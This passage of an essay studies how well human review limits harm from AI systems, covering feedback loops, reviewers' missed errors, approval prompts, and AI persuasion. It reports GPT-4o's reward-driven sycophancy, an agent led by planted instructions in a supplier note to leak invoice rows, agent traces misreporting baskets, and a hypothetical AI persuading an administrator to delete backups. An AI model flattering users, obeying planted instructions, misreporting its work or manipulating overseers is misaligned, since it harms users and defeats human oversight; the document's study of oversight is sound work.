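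*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when some of the feedback is wrong. A model wrote a program, the researchers ran it on a set of tests and showed the model one test it had failed, and the model tried again, for up to eight rounds. In 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected answers of two tests, so that a correct program would fail both. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved a smaller share of these problems after revising than they had at first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse from round to round, although it had kept improving on problems with correct tests.

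The models rarely cheated in obvious ways, such as writing a special case for the wrong test. More often they concluded that they had misunderstood the task and rewrote a correct program to solve a different one. Training on examples with wrong feedback helped. One small model solved 50.5% of the altered problems after the last round with this training, and 41.4% without it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) is less optimistic about training fixes and attributes the problem to capable models optimizing imperfect measures.

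If a person relayed the test results instead, she might notice that a test was wrong before the AI rewrote anything. Each misguided revision would also take longer. But she might misreport the results, and nobody relayed results in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

### Scientists and robots as the AI's hands

Two OpenAI biology projects used GPT-5. People carried out most of the experiments in one, and robots did in the other.

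OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on a standard two-stage method for copying DNA. The first stage joins pieces of DNA, and the second gets the joined DNA into bacteria, which copy it. For the first stage, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 procedures per round, scientists carried them out, and the best results went into the next prompt. After five rounds and 44 procedures, the best was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard method. For the second stage, GPT-5 proposed 13 procedures at once and could not revise them. The best of these improved efficiency 36-fold. Together, the two changes gave a 79-fold improvement.

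Most of the gain therefore came from the stage in which GPT-5 received no feedback. Anyone relying on slow feedback to limit what the AI could achieve would have blocked only the smaller improvement. The second stage may have had more room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that feedback is unimportant. The best procedure for the first stage appeared only in the fifth round, which suggests that the earlier results helped.

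In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed plates with 78 recipes each, robots mixed and measured them, and software sent the results back to GPT-5. People mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. After six rounds, the cost had fallen to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698.

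| | Red Queen Bio | Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the steps | Scientists | Robots, with staff handling the materials |
| Rounds | Five for joining DNA, one for getting it into bacteria | Six |
| Number tested | 44 procedures, then 13 | 29,527 recipes |
| Pace | One to two days per experimental cycle | Six rounds in six months |
| Result | 2.6-fold and 36-fold gains, 79-fold together | 40% lower cost per gram |

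Ginkgo's robotic laboratory sped up GPT-5's search by returning more results at a time. The scientists' cycles were shorter, but they tested only about nine recipes per round, compared with about 4,900 for the robots. The mixtures usually had to incubate for 20 hours, so a round would have taken most of a day even with no people involved.

The two projects are not a controlled comparison of people and robots. They had different tasks, and a 79-fold gain in efficiency isn't comparable to a 40% cut in cost. Ginkgo's conditions also changed along the way. Before the fourth round, staff improved the DNA and the cell extract used in the recipes. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Performance jumped in that round, and the experiment can't separate the effect of these changes from that of feedback. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the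 cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the new record came three rounds, or two months, after GPT-5 received the tools and papers. Neither project reported a version in which GPT-5 received shuffled results or none, so neither measured how much the feedback contributed.

A small side experiment with Red Queen Bio came closer to isolating the effect of who or what carries out the procedure. Scientists and a robot each ran the standard method and one of GPT-5's improved procedures. The improvement was 2.39-fold for the scientists and 2.13-fold for the robot, although the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies overall. Choosing the next experiment mostly requires knowing which procedure worked better, so a robot with low but consistent yields may be almost as useful to an AI as a skilled scientist. However, this was a single comparison, and it tested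 only whether the robot could reproduce an improvement the AI had already found.

### When the executor is a beginner

The scientists working with Red Queen Bio knew how to follow a laboratory procedure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much written advice helps people who don't. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together modelled the laboratory work needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

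Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The people with models also tended to get further through each task. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

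The participants could ask for corrections as often as they liked, and those with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. But a model received only what a beginner noticed and managed to describe or photograph, and 40% of the model users never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which fits the researchers' suggestion that people learn skills like sterile technique better from a demonstration than from text.

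The executor's inexperience was only part of the problem, as the models also gave wrong advice. In the DNA assembly task, they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. In the earlier formula, x falls when participants accept advice but fail to carry it out, and N falls when the advice is useless.

The trial provides weak evidence that language models don't help beginners with the whole sequence. So few people finished it that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also used models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 available only for about the last two weeks, and models have improved since then. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that the model scored 63.2% on a test of predicting how changes to real laboratory procedures affect the outcome, up from 55.8% for GPT-5.5. That test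 measures what the model knows, but a beginner still has to do the work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a newer trial in which beginners only wrote plans, and nobody tested those plans in a laboratory.

A beginner's lack of skill also limits harm only when the work must be done by hand. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. The review also describes BioMARS, a robotic system that grows cells about as well as people do by hand. An AI connected to such a system would no longer need a beginner to do the work or describe what went wrong.

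### How results get back to the AI

The thief took a day to report each result because she could visit the safe only once a day. A person at a keyboard is often much faster. If they run each suggestion and paste the error message back within 30 seconds, the AI gets 200 results in 100 minutes. They could slow this process by withholding results, but an ordinary user who wants the problem fixed has good reason to report them quickly and in full.

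The AI may also get results before any person sees its answer. Many coding assistants can run programs in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer where mistakes can't damage anything outside it. An AI could try 200 versions of the backup command there, at two seconds each, and show the administrator only the last one. This helps her if the AI is trying to get the command right, since the sandbox would probably have exposed the stray space. But it also lets a harmful search get feedback as fast as it would with direct access, even though a person reads everything that leaves the sandbox.

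A sandbox or simulator helps only as far as its results carry over to the real setting, and sometimes they don't carry over well. Smith and colleagues' cheapest recipe produced about 3 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.3 in the plates the robots used, probably because the plates let in less oxygen. An AI that could practise only on plates would have badly underestimated that recipe. Software environments are easier to reproduce than chemical ones, so I expect sandboxes to replace human feedback sooner for commands and programs than for laboratory work.

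Memory makes a slow feedback loop more effective by letting an AI build on results from earlier conversations. If the AI advising the thief forgot everything overnight, she would have to tell it each day which positions she had already tried. This would be only a minor obstacle, because 200 results fit on a sheet of paper. If the AI remembers her reports, she doesn't need notes, but she may not know which reports it is using.

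The results of advice can also reach an AI through training, even if no single conversation contains them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on this signal makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

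People read these answers before anything else happened, and their reactions still shaped the model's later answers. This feedback loop was slow, since OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But one update can draw on ratings from many conversations, much as one of Ginkgo's rounds drew on thousands of recipes. The ratings were only one cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to produce the problem, and that the model's memory of users made it worse in some cases.

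OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and started restoring the previous version the next day. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in a small trial seemed to like the update. The trial was poorly suited to revealing the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause it.

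## What do readers catch, and what do they miss?

A reader can stop only the errors she notices, and how easily she notices one depends on where it is. The administrator could face three kinds of error while freeing up disk space.

The stray space in her command is an *error in the text*. She can find it by reading the line, provided she knows how the terminal treats a space.

She can catch an *error across steps* only by comparing one request with another. Suppose the AI asked an hour ago to move the customer database into `/srv/backups/old` because another disk was full too, and she agreed. It now asks to delete that folder, saying it is out of date. Each request looks sensible on its own, but carrying out both would destroy the database.

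An *error about outside facts* doesn't show in anything the AI wrote. Suppose the AI writes a command that deletes old backups. If last night's backup failed, the old backups are the only ones left and the reader should keep them. She can learn this only by checking the backup server or hearing from someone who has.

### Missing what nothing flagged

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers divide automation bias into errors of *commission* (following bad advice) and errors of *omission* (missing what the machine did not flag). The administrator makes an error of commission if she deletes the old backups because the AI described them as duplicates. She makes an error of omission if her terminal usually warns about dangerous commands and she overlooks the stray space because no warning appeared.

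*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied something close to omission in 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent, which wrote a function directly into their file. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed automatic checks, and a comment explained the fault. In the last two, the code was wrong but passed the checks, so participants could find the fault only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running their own tests. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

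Participants readily identified the faults that the checks exposed, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%) for which the researchers had results. This puts *a* in the earlier formula at about 0.61 for this kind of error. Most participants who missed a fault did not suspect it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The share of silent faults that people resolved rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they resolved the fault (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but they probably spent some of the extra time repairing it.

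Participants' confidence revealed little about whether they had missed something, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants resolved one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher, out of five, on the task where they succeeded. A manager assessing a review might therefore ask what the reviewer checked instead of whether she is confident.

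After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants resolved 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the rise, but people who approve an AI's work and move on usually never learn what they missed, so they have less reason to check differently next time.

Readers may check less thoroughly in everyday work than in a laboratory. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 software developers who said they relied on spot-checks and rules of thumb instead of full review.

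### What an approval prompt leaves out

Many agents pause before a consequential action and ask a person to approve it. The prompt usually describes only that action, so it gives the person little help in catching an error that spans several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it breaks the user's rule.

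Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation. A *local* violation is visible in the request itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. They recruited 80 volunteers, who each decided on 12 requests, making 960 decisions in all. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

- The *conventional prompt* gave a short description of the action.
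- The *exact action* display added details such as the file and the recipient.
- The *log* also showed the user's original instructions and every earlier step in time order.
- The *ledger* contained the same facts as the log but connected them. It quoted the user's restriction, then stated in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the evidence. It left the volunteer to judge whether this broke the rule.

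| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

If the AI had acted directly with no automatic filter, every unsafe request would have gone through. Even with the conventional prompt, people refused 45% of these requests. With the ledger, they approved unsafe requests less than half as often as with the conventional prompt, and the median decision took about twice as long.

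Most of that improvement came from giving people more facts. The ledger only rearranged the facts in the log, and its benefit is less certain. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Because the interval includes zero, the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals.

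The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media, so professional reviewers might do better or worse. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis plan in advance, which makes it easier to mistake chance patterns for findings. Half the requests were unsafe, a far higher proportion than most people would see at work.

If one request in 100 were unsafe and people approved and refused at the same rates as in the study, then out of 10,000 requests, people with the conventional prompt would approve 55 of the 100 unsafe ones and refuse 825 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. With the ledger, they would approve 24 unsafe requests and refuse about 1,400 legitimate ones. For each unsafe approval avoided, people would refuse about 19 more legitimate requests and, at the median times, spend an extra hour and a half reading. A hospital might gladly accept that tradeoff to protect patient records,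 but few people would accept it to keep a holiday photo in the right folder. People may also be less attentive when unsafe requests are rare, which would make the actual tradeoff worse.

Errors across steps remained harder to catch, even with the fuller displays. With the log, volunteers approved 10 of 40 local violations and 29 of 80 cumulative ones. With the ledger, they approved 7 of 40 and 22 of 80. When the violation depended on a connection through several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each display. A single sentence may be too short to explain how a file reached its current state through several other files.

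Software can help trace where a file came from. Hossain and colleagues tested the program behind the ledger separately, with no people involved, and let it block any action that it classified as forbidden or could not assess. With one agent, attack runs that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 52 of 120 to 6 of 120. The program also detected fewer of the cumulative violations (86%) than of the local ones (95%). It had a complete record of the agent's actions and an explicit rule to compare them with, whereas the administrator's company may have no written rule against deleting a folder that holds the database.

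### Clearer displays and false confidence

Some agents show people a *trace*, a record of their steps and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, of whether traces help people find mistakes. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants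 noticed that.

These are errors about outside facts, but the trace could still help by showing where the agent had guessed. However, it was so long and repetitive that people missed such details. A trace can also be wrong. When one participant ordered a pizza, the trace listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it even though the browser showed two.

The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a text with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each design came with different tasks, which may account for some of the gap. But participants' explanations also suggest that the design mattered. People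 who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the process very clearly, but the process can look reasonable even when the answer is wrong, for example when the agent opens the right page and copies the wrong price.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. With 12 participants, none of these estimates is precise, but the combination is worrying because a reader who approves a bad step with doubts may check the result later and still have time to repair it, while a reader who is sure has no reason to check. A display that leaves *a* unchanged could therefore still raise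 *u*, the share of damage that nobody undoes in time.

### Doctors who had the right answer

The clearest evidence on errors of commission comes from studies in which people answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and answer again. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions this way, giving 736 pairs of answers. After the physician's first answer, a system named CORA showed its answer with passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and then made a final choice.

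Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA gave a wrong answer in 92 of the 736 cases. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. In the other 644, it rose from 73% to 90%.

In 48 cases, the physician began with the right answer and CORA offered a wrong one. CORA always cited passages, but physicians didn't always think that any of them supported its answer. Physicians who saw no support kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%), while those who thought they saw support kept theirs in only 8 of 23 (35%). A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and a busy reader may not notice.

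Citations also helped people accept good advice. Physicians who were wrong when CORA was right switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a passage supported it and 34% of the time if they did not. Removing the citations might therefore have prevented some harmful changes of mind, but also a larger number of useful ones.

The contrast between 92% and 35% rests on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already believed the answer may have been more willing to see support for it. The questions with convincing passages may also have been harder. The rise in overall accuracy has a similar weakness, because no group reconsidered the questions without CORA.

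*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like a much lower rate of harmful deference. In the study, 28 people working in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they estimated the percentages again while seeing an AI's estimate. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum a sample needs for a common form of DNA sequencing.

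In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI help, or about 7%, an expert who had been right before switched to the wrong side when the AI's figure was wrong. In another 29, an expert corrected an earlier mistake with the help of a correct AI figure. On average, AI help still brought the estimates closer to the true percentages.

The experts' final estimates were about halfway between their own first figure and the AI's, slightly closer to their own. An expert who moves only halfway may still make the same decision as one who adopts the AI's figure completely. For example, if the true figure and the expert's first estimate are both 20% and the AI reports 40%, moving halfway gives 30%, which is on the wrong side of the 25% threshold. If the AI reports 28% instead, moving halfway gives 24%, and the expert stays on the right side.

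The experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images. They crossed to the wrong side of the cutoff equally often with and without it, in 19 of 280 assessments each, but they relied more on the AI under time pressure. In these harmful cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. Some of the 38 changes may have had little to do with the AI. The same person judging an image by eye can estimate 24% one week and 27% another, and nobody repeated the task without AI help to measure how often that happens.

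### Why the two medical studies differ

Chanda and colleagues found that physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%) when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of 7% in pathology. Most of the gap arises because the two studies used different denominators. Chanda and colleagues counted only cases in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong, while Rosbach and colleagues counted every assessment, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

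In 17 of 736 cases (2.3%), CORA was wrong and the physicians gave up a right answer, with or without a convincing citation. That is about a third of the pathology study's rate, counted the same way. Even if the physicians had given way every time, the figure would have been 48 of 736, or 6.5%. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean they were more sceptical, because CORA was wrong in only one case in eight. The pathology AI made substantial errors on about half the images, so the pathology experts had many more chances to follow it into a mistake. A figure like 7% therefore measures how often harm occurred with one particular AI. Predicting what happens with another requires the rate among cases where the AI is wrong.

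Some outputs were also easier to check than others. A physician could compare CORA's answer with a passage of text, but a pathology expert could properly check a percentage only by counting cells, which takes too long for routine work. In the Python study, too, the share of silent faults that people resolved varied more between tasks (from 8% to 75%) than between beginners and advanced programmers.

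In the pathology study, people with more years of experience relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its figure) to 1 (adopting it), reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or about 0.18 in total between those with less than 5 years and those with more than 15. Relying less on the AI reduces the harm to patients when it is wrong, but also the benefit to them when it is right.

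Neither medical study can show much about how stakes affect checking, because both were online exercises in which no patient's treatment depended on the answers. A physician with a patient in the room might check more carefully, or might have less time to check. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked important work more closely and let minor work through. These self-reports are weak evidence, particularly since some of the users admitted that when busy they might not notice they had stopped checking.

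Automation bias varies for so many reasons that no single figure will fit every workplace. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that people deferred heavily to AI recommendations in some studies and hardly at all in others. They suspect that much of the disagreement comes from poor descriptions of the tasks and participants.

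### Plans beyond the reader's understanding

Participants in all these studies worked on problems that a capable person in their field could solve. A more advanced AI may propose something its reader could not have devised and can't follow. Yudkowsky raised this problem in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, and it is the most serious objection to relying on a reader.

Suppose the AI proposes new settings for all 400 of the company's servers, chosen so that each one depends on many others. The administrator reads every line and recognises every command, but she can't tell whether the system will collapse on its busiest day. Her review delays the plan, but her approval is no evidence that it is safe. Extra time or a second reader with the same knowledge wouldn't help much. Plans like this will become more common as AI improves and readers' abilities stay roughly the same.

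The usual reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 2,021 may take 14 divisions if you try each prime number in turn. Checking the answer, 43 × 47, takes one multiplication. The thief from the previous section could need 200 attempts to find a safe's combination, but anyone can check a proposed combination by trying it once. Someone checking an AI's answer doesn't need to know how the AI found it.

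Ease of checking also seems to affect how much people rely on AI. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise.

Whether the reply works depends on the task.

| What the AI provides | How a reader could check it | Is checking easier than producing? |
|---|---|---|
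| The factors of a large number | Multiply them | Yes |
| One recipe that contains tuna | Read the ingredients | Yes |
| A list of every tuna recipe on a website | Search the website again | No |
| The percentage of tumour cells in an image | Count the cells | No |
| A program that passes its tests | Work out which cases the tests leave out | Sometimes |
| A ten-year economic policy | Wait to see what happens | No, and the result comes too late |

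The two recipe tasks show how a small change in the request can remove the advantage. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to have the agent find all the tuna appetisers on a cooking site, and five of ten attempts ended with a wrong list. Readers can quickly confirm that a listed recipe belongs there, but they can't tell from the list whether one is missing. Safety claims often depend on the same kind of completeness. For example, "This plan has no dangerous side effects" is a claim about every side effect, including those that neither the AI nor the reader has thought of.

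Checking a long plan in small pieces protects people only if safe pieces guarantee a safe whole. Piecewise checking works for mathematical proofs because, if every line follows from earlier lines, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A person or program can therefore check a million-line proof without grasping the whole of it, though a person still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. In a workflow, reading invoices, copying rows into a file and sending a file to an auditor may all be acceptable steps, but the sequence can still break the user's rule. Someone or something therefore has to keep track of how the steps combine.

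The objection holds for the server settings if the administrator cannot test them together. If she can replay the busiest day of last year on a copy of the system, she can reject settings that fail without understanding why they failed. The reliability of this test depends on how closely the copy matches the real system, and she would still miss a fault that appears only under conditions that did not occur last year.

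A reader could also refuse everything she doesn't understand. That would stop dangerous plans, along with many good ones, but only if she recognizes when she doesn't understand. The programmers who were highly confident in code with silent faults would have approved most of it under this rule.

Instead of refusing, she can ask for a plan she can check. The AI could change one server at a time, with a day between changes and a simple way to restore the old settings. To free up disk space, it could move the old backups to a spare disk for a month before deleting them. These plans are slower and may perform worse than the ones the AI would otherwise have chosen. The company gives up some of the benefit of a more capable AI so that its staff can judge the AI's decisions.

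## Can the text itself change the reader's judgement?

Even when an AI's plan is simple enough for the administrator to check, she may approve something harmful because the AI has persuaded her that it is a good idea. Suppose it openly proposes permanently deleting every backup. It points out that the backups contain former customers' personal data, that thieves might steal them, and that the company could then face a large fine. All of that may be true, but the AI doesn't mention that the company could encrypt the backups instead. She understands what the command will do and runs it because she now wants the backups gone.

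The AI has changed her view of whether deleting the backups is worthwhile. She has not missed an error in the request, so a clearer description of the deletion would add nothing to what she knows.

### One argument weakens several stages

In the formula from the first section, persuasion raises both the acceptance rate *a* and the execution rate *x*. The belief that leads the administrator to accept the deletion also keeps her from hesitating when she carries it out. Persuasion can raise *u* as well, because someone who thinks the backups were a liability won't try to recover them. The figures below are invented.

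| | Accepted (*a*) | Carried out (*x*) | Damage not undone (*u*) | Share of the potential damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only states its harmful requests | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| AI argues for them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 65% |

If the company tested how often she accepts persuasive requests but took *x* and *u* from her ordinary work, it would estimate that 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of the damage gets through, less than a third of the true figure.

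Persuasion is therefore a common-cause failure, like the night shift in the earlier example. But tiredness affects her judgement of harmful and harmless requests alike, whereas an AI with a harmful goal can argue hardest for the requests she most needs to refuse. A colleague who runs the commands without seeing the argument may still have doubts, unless she repeats the argument to him.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

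People have worried about this since at least 2002, when Yudkowsky began playing the AI in informal "AI box" role-plays. He reported that some of the people guarding him agreed to let him out.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. The preprint, which appeared in June and was revised in November, covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation lasting a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They talked to a person or an AI arguing for the position or, in the control group, to an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

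The human persuaders included world-championship debaters, who could research the issues in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points compared with the control conversation, 6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. They also tested an AI limited to roughly a debater's message length and writing speed.

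| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Opinion change compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points less |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points less |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points less |

The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters, which suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds, while the restricted one made about 12. A person can read 294 words in a little over a minute, but she can't look up the claims that quickly.

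Participants were also poor at recognizing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had "lied or made things up".

In the third experiment, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm fell 5.9 points short of the AI, although they had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. In the fourth, canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for until 2023. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

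### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared 19 language models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. A model trained with ten times as much computing was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Giving the model information about the individual reader added less than half a point on average. Instructions mattered more than either, as models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

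Training after the initial stage could matter even more. OpenAI trained two versions of GPT-4o differently after that stage, and they differed by 3.5 points even though they were thought to be the same size.

One method tested was a small working version of the AI in Armstrong's 2012 objection, which selects its text for the reader's reaction. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the reader's opinion. At every turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but the leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. These gains are modest, but the method could choose only among replies to the same instructions, and a more capable AI could presumably search more widely and predict reactions better.

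The most persuasive settings also tended to produce more false claims. When one version of GPT-4o was told to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, telling a model to fabricate information did not make it measurably more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, so an honest AI under the same pressure to persuade could also mislead its reader.

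### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Moral judgements may matter more to whether someone refuses, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on them lasted at least two weeks.

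This fading is reassuring if a harmful plan requires people to stay convinced for a year. It offers little protection before an irreversible step, because the administrator has to believe the argument only until she presses Enter. Making her wait a month might remove more than half of the effect, but few companies would wait that long to free up disk space, and these experiments did not measure how much of it fades overnight.

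### From opinions to actions

Moving someone 14 points on a scale is a much smaller effect than getting her to destroy her employer's data. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested an intermediate step, in which AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

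The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already supported it, so an AI may most easily get people to do things they are already inclined to do. One conversation can raise both *a* and *x*, but a measured change in opinion is a poor guide to how much *x* will rise.

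Some experiments gave participants a small stake in choosing well. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a quiz with two options per question. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong option, participants chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when a paid human persuader did so. Some would have chosen it anyway. Participants agreed with Claude much more often when it argued for the right option (88.6%), so they did not simply follow whatever it argued. They could probably resist better than participants in the policy debates because they already knew some of the answers.

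*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports tests of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In an investment task, people who talked to the AI were more likely to stake part of a small bonus on their chosen strategy than people who read one-sided information cards. The AI had less effect on the topic of health supplements, so a rate measured in one field may not hold in another, such as running servers. In conversations about public policy, telling the AI to use tactics such as guilt and fear raised the share of replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make it detectably more effective.

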